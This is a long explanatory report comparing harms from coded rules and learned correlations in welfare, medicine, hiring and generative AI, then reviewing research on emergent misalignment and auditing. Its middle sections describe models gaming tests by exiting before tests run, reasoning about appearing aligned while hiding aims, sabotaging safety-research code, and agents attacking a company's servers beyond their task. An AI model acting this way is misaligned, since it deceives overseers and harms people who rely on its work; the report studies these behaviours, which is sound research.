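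By the end of the study, 7,484 of the patients with credit had received a kidney. Some of them would have received one anyway, so this is not the number of extra transplants.

The equations affected many more people than those who received credit. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing the multiplier from the CKD-EPI equation would raise the share of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of about 981,000 people. A changed classification does not prove that the old one harmed a particular patient. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared the equation's estimates of kidney function with direct measurements in 1,658 Black adults and found the estimates imprecise, but it also linked the multiplier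 to a later date of eligibility for a transplant.

Removing the multiplier was simple, but repairing the damage required old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received credit, while 104 lacked the required records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, perhaps partly because some hospitals had more staff to search for records.

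### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical imaging has a case similar to the kidney equation, but involving a learned correlation. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained the model mentioned earlier that relied on a metal token in chest X-rays. Their training images came from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from the other. The model could therefore improve its predictions during training by identifying where an X-ray came from, which a neural network could do almost perfectly.

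If each hospital supplied 1,000 images, about 350 would show pneumonia, 340 of them from the first hospital. A model that ignored the lungs and rated every image from the first hospital as high risk would catch 97% of the cases. Within either hospital, it could not distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it, because every patient would get the same score. Zech and colleagues' model was less crude, but it performed worse on X-rays from a third hospital system than on new images from the two it had trained on.

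Models can learn demographic shortcuts as well. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that imaging models often encoded patients' race, sex and age, and that models that encoded them more strongly tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. The researchers could reduce these gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the correction often did not carry over to other hospitals. Similarly, the correction to Amsterdam's model did not carry over to new applicants.

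These experiments measured errors on stored images, not injuries to patients, so they give no count of people harmed to compare with the 21,000 who lost time on the kidney waiting list. The transplant system had records of who was waiting and could recalculate when each person should have qualified. But if a doctor misses a case of pneumonia after relying on a model, the patient's record may look the same as it would after any other missed diagnosis.

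### Screening job applicants

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup set its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. One applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. She applied again with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

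The commission counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the software had rejected because of their age. It sued in 2022, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, at most about $1,800 per person, while denying wrongdoing. The cut-off was deliberate, and the software applied it as programmed. It still counts as a specification error because the company should not have wanted the result.

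No one has shown that Amazon's screening tool, which gave lower ratings to résumés that mentioned women's clubs, kept anyone from getting a job. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon began work on the tool in 2014 and recognised the problem the next year. Engineers stopped the tool from penalising the terms they had found, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

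iTutorGroup's age limit harmed more than 200 known victims, while Amazon's tool has no known victims. This difference is due at least as much to Amazon's decision to abandon its tool as to the type of error. A rejected applicant could expose the age limit by changing one field on a form, but to expose the pattern in Amazon's tool, an applicant would have had to guess which phrases mattered and submit many versions of the same résumé.

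### Instructions that misfired

Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, can add written instructions to a user's request, a kind of specification that the older systems lacked. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it produced images of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Within weeks, Google stopped the model from generating images of people. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It did not say how much of this tuning was done through written instructions and how much through training, so it is uncertain whether the instructions were at fault. The feature did not return until August, which suggests that fixing it took more than deleting an instruction.

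Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clearer case. In May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. xAI blamed outdated instructions that a software update had put back into use for 16 hours, and removed them. They included instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

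Millions of people could see these posts, but there is no sensible way to count the victims. The offensive material presumably hurt some readers, and that harm is hard to compare with an unlawful debt or a delayed transplant. Unlike Robodebt, both failures were immediately obvious to ordinary users, and the companies acted within days or weeks.

Stereotypes that models learn by themselves are less noticeable. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that women appeared in only 3% of the pictures of judges it generated with Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, although 34% of US judges were women. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models similar statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical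 murder trials. Training with human feedback made the models more positive when race was mentioned openly, but did not remove this hidden bias. Because the study used hypothetical trials and models that are now old, up to GPT-4, it shows a tendency but not how many real decisions it has affected.

The two kinds of error also interacted in these cases. Google was trying to avoid images that showed only one type of person, a pattern learned from data, but it specified the correction badly. Grok could match the tone of an extremist post only because it had learned from its training data how extremists write.

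### Why written rules dominate the record

Some of the difference in known harm reflects how easily people can find and prove each kind of error. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) could explain in a few sentences how averaging worked and why it failed for people with irregular work. The judge concluded that ministers and senior officials should have known it was unreliable. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam who suspected discrimination would have had to find out that a model was involved, then obtain it and test it. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years doing this. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it that level of access. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

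Large harms from learned correlations may therefore be missing from the record or hidden inside other scandals. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, which came to light in 2019, officials used a learned model as one way to choose which parents to investigate. Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role is still unclear. If that role was large, the count would look less one-sided.

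Institutions also kept some errors going after people had pointed them out. The royal commission judged that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the scheme ran for about two thirds of its life after that. The harm from those years is evidence about the officials in charge as much as about coded rules, since they might have defended a learned model just as stubbornly. Still, the case undermines the hope that an error will do little damage if people can read it, because people read this one and officials kept issuing debts.

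Coded rules have had more time to do harm, and they have often applied to more people. The kidney multiplier was in use 18 years before Rotterdam's model. Robodebt covered a country, while the Rotterdam and Amsterdam models each covered a city. A fair comparison of the risk from each kind would divide the number of people harmed by the number exposed, but nobody has a list of all the systems in use, including those that worked well.

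A catalogue of AI failures would not show which kind has done more harm either. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, taken from a database with contributions from journalists and others. They sorted the cases by what went wrong, such as poor design, impossible tasks and exaggerated claims. These categories do not separate written rules from learned patterns. They also cite research showing that many supposedly intelligent systems in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules. One of their examples is MIDAS, a Michigan system that falsely accused over 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. Someone who counted every system labelled AI as machine learning could easily attribute harm done by a coded rule to learned correlations.

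These biases all tend to make written rules look worse by comparison, except for the mislabelling of hand-written systems as AI, which makes learned models look worse. None of them changes the size of Robodebt, whose 433,000 debts are about 100 times the number of investigations in Rotterdam. That gap would remain even if every one of those investigations was unjustified. Written rules have done more of the harm counted so far, but the count cannot show that a learned model used on the same scale by the same people would have been safer.

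### The cases side by side

| Field and case | Source of harm | People affected | Duration | How it came to light | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare: Robodebt | Coded rule | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | July 2015 to November 2019 | Legal advice, tribunal decisions, public complaints and a court case | Government cancelled the debts; redress of about A$2.4 billion |
| Welfare: Rotterdam | Learned patterns, with questionable inputs | About 1,000 investigated each year; number wrongly chosen unknown | 2017 to 2021 | Auditors and internal checks; journalists later tested the model | City suspended the model |
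| Welfare: Amsterdam | Learned patterns | Applicants in a pilot; number unknown | June to August 2023 | City's own tests | City retrained the model, then shelved it |
| Medicine: kidney equations | Coded multiplier | Over 21,000 credited with lost waiting time; many more had inflated results | 1999 to 2022 for transplant listing | Multiplier was public; doctors and researchers challenged it | Transplant system banned it and backdated waiting times |
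| Medicine: X-ray models | Learned shortcuts | No count of patients | Research experiments | Tests on images from other hospitals | Corrections often failed at new hospitals |
| Hiring: iTutorGroup | Coded age limit | More than 200 applicants | 2020 | Applicant changed her date of birth | $365,000 settlement |
| Hiring: Amazon | Learned patterns from past hiring | No known victims | 2014 to early 2017, in development | Company's engineers | Company abandoned the tool |
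| Generative AI: Gemini | Tuning, possibly including written instructions | No meaningful count | Weeks in February 2024 | Users saw the images | Google paused images of people until August |
| Generative AI: Grok, July 2025 | Written instructions | No meaningful count | 16 hours | Users saw the posts | xAI removed the instructions |
| Generative AI: stereotypes | Learned associations | Unknown | Continuing | Researchers and journalists compared many outputs | Partial; human feedback left hidden bias in place |

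## Whether a small specification error can spread through learning

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a mistake in a single reward. The habit did no harm, but it spread to conversations where the reward had never applied and persisted in a later model. Specification errors and learned correlations each have their own share of the total harm if their effects merely add up, but those shares are much harder to separate if a mistake in a reward also produces learned behaviour elsewhere.

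### A habit that outlived its reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". OpenAI gave the model written instructions to be playful and not to take itself too seriously, and used a reward to encourage this style during training. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

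The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins doubled from 4% to 8% with the instructions, it might also double from 0.05% to 0.1% without them.

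OpenAI explains the spread as a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model produces more of them. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. At that stage the habit no longer depends on the Nerdy reward, because the model is imitating text that already contains goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model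 to avoid mentioning these creatures.

OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the reused answers, so how much of the spread those answers caused is uncertain. Even so, correcting the reward did not fix a model that had already learned from the results of the original reward.

### Insecure code

In experiments, narrow training has produced much worse behaviour than a verbal tic. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

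*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that experiment. One model learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned under the original tests. The effect therefore depended not only on the flawed code but also on whether users had asked for the flaws or the assistant had slipped them into the work of someone who trusted it.

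The training target in this experiment was deliberately wrong, but a developer could make a similar mistake by training on unchecked code. A model that followed the target exactly would write insecure code. The target did not cover Nazis or medicine, so anything the model said about them was unspecified behaviour.

The effect does not appear consistently across models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became more misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But Schreiber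 and Goldstein used the copy trained on secure code to decide when to stop, and a developer who had not noticed the bad data would not have that copy.

### Cheating on programming tasks

Developers are more likely to write a flawed reward than to collect thousands of examples of sabotage. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking has similar effects. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents added to its training text or in hints in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model earned its reward by passing tests. One way to cheat is to make the program exit before any test has run, so the grader finds no failures.

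Once the model had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in situations unlike its coding tasks. Half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training, using human feedback on conversations, improved its behaviour in conversations, but the model remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted more independently.

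Adding a line to the training instructions worked better. It told the model that hacking was encouraged because it would help the researchers understand their training environments. The model still cheated, but on the other tests it was no more misaligned than a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder line, which said only that the task was to make the grading script pass, worked just as well. This method is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The company compares it to a party game in which players have to lie, so nobody concludes that a friend who lies in the game is dishonest.

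Training still rewarded cheating after the line was added, but the line changed what cheating implied about the model. The wider misbehaviour therefore required both a flawed reward and an association, learned earlier from human text, between cheating and other bad conduct.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the study with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. One small model, Olmo 7B, framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. Its average across six tests was 12.8%, and a copy trained without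 the opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time but scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the problem and the remedy. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and they became more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, the models that learned to cheat behaved about as well as those that did not.

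Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could break the association in advance, without changing the instructions during reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. This seemed to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably and kept to that view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

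The same technique did work when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. A developer who checked only what the model said about reward hacking would have expected the opposite result.

### What later training leaves behind

If misalignment spreads from a mistake in training, more training on good examples might remove it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. GPT-4o's misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on, 0.41% were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The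 later training therefore removed most of the misalignment but left a small amount that ordinary questions rarely revealed.

Mixing good and bad examples hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the coding format. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models answered general questions normally, but one gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip.

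The educational control from the original experiment turned out to have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes behaved well on standard questions. When the questions also mentioned preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. (For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.)

Inoculation prompts can leave hidden behaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing it as a malicious assistant. When tested without an instruction, it behaved much better than models trained without inoculation. But it gave misaligned answers when told to be honest and direct, and did so especially often when told to be politically incorrect and match the tone of a post. The second instruction closely resembles the ones xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

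These models learned from fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced misalignment. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time under the original inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers, and about 12% after training on its own. Training on written reasoning also helped, but neither change eliminated the misalignment.

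*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for training that makes a model's answers more consistent. Nearly every model became less misaligned overall, but the most severe answers declined less. A falling average can therefore overstate the improvement in the most severe answers.

### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, and narrow training strengthens it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this character in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once with an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and once with one that presented the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected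 how the instruction described the speaker. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated topics.

Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing this part of its activity. If h is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the network, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that represent the reckless speaker, the calculation replaces h with

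h − UUᵀh

When Nadaf removed the reckless directions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the reckless directions to a model with no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

This is good evidence that the directions helped cause the misalignment in that model. But removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the harmful data taught. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from learning much from the data at all, which would make it less surprising that no broader misalignment appeared.

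Another explanation is that the model infers intent. Bad code supplied without warning is evidence about the kind of assistant that would write it, and the model may come to act like that assistant on other subjects. This would explain the results of the educational control and of inoculation prompting. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) adds support from experiments that put harmful text in models' prompts without further training. Human raters judged 26.3% of the model's later answers to be broadly misaligned when harmful sports advice appeared as a demonstration of how to answer, and 1.3% when the same advice appeared as a document.

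Nadaf's results on intent are mixed. The first step of training on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after full training, models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. This did not reproduce the original experiment, in which plain insecure code led to more misaligned answers than the educational version.

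Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) think that ordinary similarity explains more of emergent misalignment than a hidden character does. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, the model gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When they instead told a model to act evil, its answers showed no such pattern, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment differs from adopting a persona.

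Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before harmful training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterward. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

Similarity explains the fish recipes and the Python format especially well. It explains less well why a question close to insecure code should get a cruel answer rather than a careless one. Inferred intent could explain the cruelty, and similarity could explain where it appears, so both may be partly right. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that choosing between the explanations is impossible because researchers have tested them on different models and data.

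In all three explanations, the outcome depends largely on learned associations, so a developer who examined only the faulty reward or target could not tell how far the resulting behaviour would spread.

### A written rule against a faulty reward

Developers might hope to limit the effects of a faulty reward by first teaching the model good principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this approach on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrote constitutions, documents that describe how the model should behave, with rules such as being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They taught the model these rules through artificial documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed them.

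The researchers then trained the model in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the task, so it could pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on one set of problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution, in about a quarter of the training, did not reduce the cheating. Those rewards came from short conversations, some about not gaming a measure, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to coding.

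Some of the earlier training survived, although the faulty reward overrode it on the kind of task where that reward applied. On short writing tasks with an exploitable grading method, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contained, the models trained on a constitution cheated about half as often as the model trained without one. Broad misalignment of the kind Betley and colleagues had found stayed near zero in all the models.

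The experiment used one small model, and all the coding environments allowed cheating, which would be unusual in practice. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that conflicts between rewards and rules may have contributed to recent incidents. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, although they noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. The experiment makes that explanation plausible but does not test it.

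### How large the effect is

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Another language model usually judges the answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) regraded one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

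Gupta and colleagues also trained a small model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after training on crude jokes about bodily functions and similar material. Neither dataset suggests an intention to harm, so misalignment rates of a few per cent may result from any unusual training, or from a general weakening of earlier safety training. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code is therefore not necessarily due to anything specific to insecure code.

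Domingues and colleagues tried to measure the effect more carefully. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. If r is how often a model misbehaves before training and r′ is how often it does afterwards, their measure is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise in the rate of misbehavior from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4, because the model has moved two fifths of the way to misbehaving every time. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Scores had no clear relationship with model size, but the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

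Their results also show that a standard test can miss a change. Models trained on insecure code scored 0% on average on the eight questions that most studies use, but on the wider tests the same models had become more discriminatory, by 0.18 on the researchers' measure. Some published rates may therefore be too high, while others don't reflect real changes.

### Good behaviour spreads too

The process that spreads bad behaviour can also spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with 5% of its data devoted to traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. A comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three.

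In a stricter test, the additional examples covered only health, but the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. The researchers later took a model with the broader set of traits and trained it to give harmful medical answers. Its behaviour on other tests deteriorated less than the comparison model's.

Learning can also extend the effects of a well-chosen reward, which weakens the argument that learning makes specification errors worse. This doesn't mean the two effects cancel out. Khursheed and colleagues' models had learned a rule against cheating but still cheated when a reward favoured it. A developer would need to know which effect is stronger in a particular case before relying on good behaviour to spread.

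### Why the harms do not add up

The experiments with inoculation prompts show the interaction most clearly, at least in the models where the effect appears.

| Reward | Instructions during training | Does the model learn to cheat? | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating does not work | No permission to cheat | No | Low |
| Cheating works | No permission to cheat | Yes | Higher |
| Cheating works | Permission to cheat | Yes | Low |

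Suppose cheating does 10 units of harm by itself and the misbehaviour that spreads from it does another 30. Correcting the reward would prevent all 40 units, and breaking the learned association would prevent 30. If we credited each cause with the harm that removing it would prevent, we would count 70 units, when only 40 exist. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask what share of the harm came from the specification and what share from learning.

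Correcting the reward still prevents more harm in this example, which supports the view that specification errors matter most. But the correction has to come before the model learns from the error, and OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5. The example also supports the opposing view, because most of the harm occurs outside the tasks the reward covers, where a reviewer reading the reward would have no reason to look.

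The evidence that small errors can have serious effects is weaker than these experiments may suggest. The goblins came from a minor mistake and spread widely, but did no damage. The serious misbehaviour came from a lot of bad training, such as a dataset made up entirely of insecure code or environments in which the model came to cheat almost every time. The closest case to a small error with serious effects is one of Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, in which only 5% of the examples contained insecure code. Models trained on it became misaligned, but mainly when a question resembled the code they had learned from.

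## Whether unspecified behaviour can be found before it does harm

Reviewers can read a specification, but to find unspecified behaviour, auditors have to search a model's answers, training data or internal activity. They have more ways to do this than they did a few years ago, and AI models now do much of the searching, but each method misses some kinds of behaviour.

### Checking what developers wrote

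Several AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Auditors can check whether the models follow such a document and whether the document makes sense.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. A language model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 16 models answered them, and other models judged whether the answers complied. When each company's own model acted as the judge, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's score is hard to interpret because the rules used for Google came from Sparrow, an older chatbot.

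In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the specs themselves. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's model, had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs.

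Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores and set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5. The standard deviation would be 1.5 if, for example, six answers scored 1 and six scored 4.

Disagreement among models was a good indicator of faults in the specification. The researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Where the models disagreed most, judges found fault with all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The specification told models to assume the best about users but also to withhold dangerous information. A model given a request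 with both a research use and a harmful use could therefore break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

Any two of the judges, which were also language models, gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. Developers can use such disputes to find which sentences in the specification need rewriting.

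A test built from a specification inherits its errors. In its document, OpenAI told models to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic advice. When models instead explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life, Ahmed and colleagues' judges marked them as non-compliant. A test that compared Robodebt's software with its own formula would have passed the false A$6,500 debt in the earlier example. Stress tests like those of Zhang and colleagues can expose contradictions, but they would have missed the error in Robodebt's formula because the formula was consistent.

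### Comparing error rates

The simplest test for behaviour that nobody specified compares a model's mistakes across groups of people. The auditor needs the model's answers, the correct answers and each person's group to calculate an error rate for each group. Amsterdam used this method to find that its fraud model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and versions of them in mainstream American English. On average, the models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to favour mainstream American English, even if its developers never mentioned dialect.

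Comparing groups works only if the auditor chooses the right ones. Someone who compared the cow classifier's errors by breed might find no difference, because the errors depended on the ground in the photo. Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. The auditor may also lack the correct answers. Rotterdam had labels only for people it had investigated, so nobody could count the fraud its model overlooked among everyone else.

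### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can run a counterfactual test without knowing the correct answers, by giving a model two inputs that differ in a single feature and measuring the change in its output. Lighthouse Reports did this when it switched the recorded gender of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, and so did the applicant who gave iTutorGroup a later date of birth.

This method also depends on what the auditor thinks to change, so it can miss a feature that stands in for another. If an auditor had changed only the name on a résumé, Amazon's tool might have given the same score, because the phrase "women's chess club captain" would still have been there.

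In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reduced this dependence by having AI models choose the changes. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers to each prompt, and one model reads them for anything unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the unexpected behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error when asked for a random number. CHIVE traced the error to misleading names in the code, so renaming them should stop Gemma from making it.

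The measured effect of each edit is solid evidence, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations based on it are probably incomplete or partly wrong. CHIVE can also find only behaviour that appears in its set of prompts and that the first model flags as odd.

### Prejudice that overt tests missed

Hofmann and co-authors (2024) studied dialect prejudice in language models with a counterfactual test that changed the dialect without mentioning race. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, note that the contrast between the models' hidden prejudice and their positive answers about race was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. An auditor who only asked those models about Black people would have concluded that the training had removed the prejudice.

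Haq and Saldías also describe a study by Bai and others in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests but clear bias on indirect ones. Larger models tended to show more indirect bias than smaller ones.

Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, using about 24,000 responses on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

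When users said they were Black, the models refused more requests and gave answers that were less similar to a reference text. When users wrote in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were closer to the reference text than answers to users of standard English. But dialect users also received more negative content, especially about politics and religion. Testing only for the effects of stated identity would have revealed the refusals but not the negative content.

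These results do not show whether the prejudice found in 2024 persists, because Haq and Saldías did not ask the models to assign jobs or criminal sentences. The dialect also appeared only in a short instruction, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help. *Rejected Dialects* suggests one way the prejudice could persist: reward models that give lower scores to a dialect would reinforce the prejudice during training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports another covert effect, in which models change the dialect without flagging the change.

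### Testing for shortcuts in medical images

An auditor who suspects that a medical imaging model recognises the hospital instead of the disease can test this by scoring the model separately within each hospital. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model that rated every image from the first hospital as high risk would have an AUC of about 0.79 on the combined images, which looks respectable, but only 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than guessing.

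A stronger test uses images from a hospital that supplied no training data, as Zech and colleagues did with their pneumonia model. But the same shortcut may work at the new hospital. If doctors at every hospital insert a drain before they X-ray a collapsed lung, a model could detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung and pass the test at every hospital. It would miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

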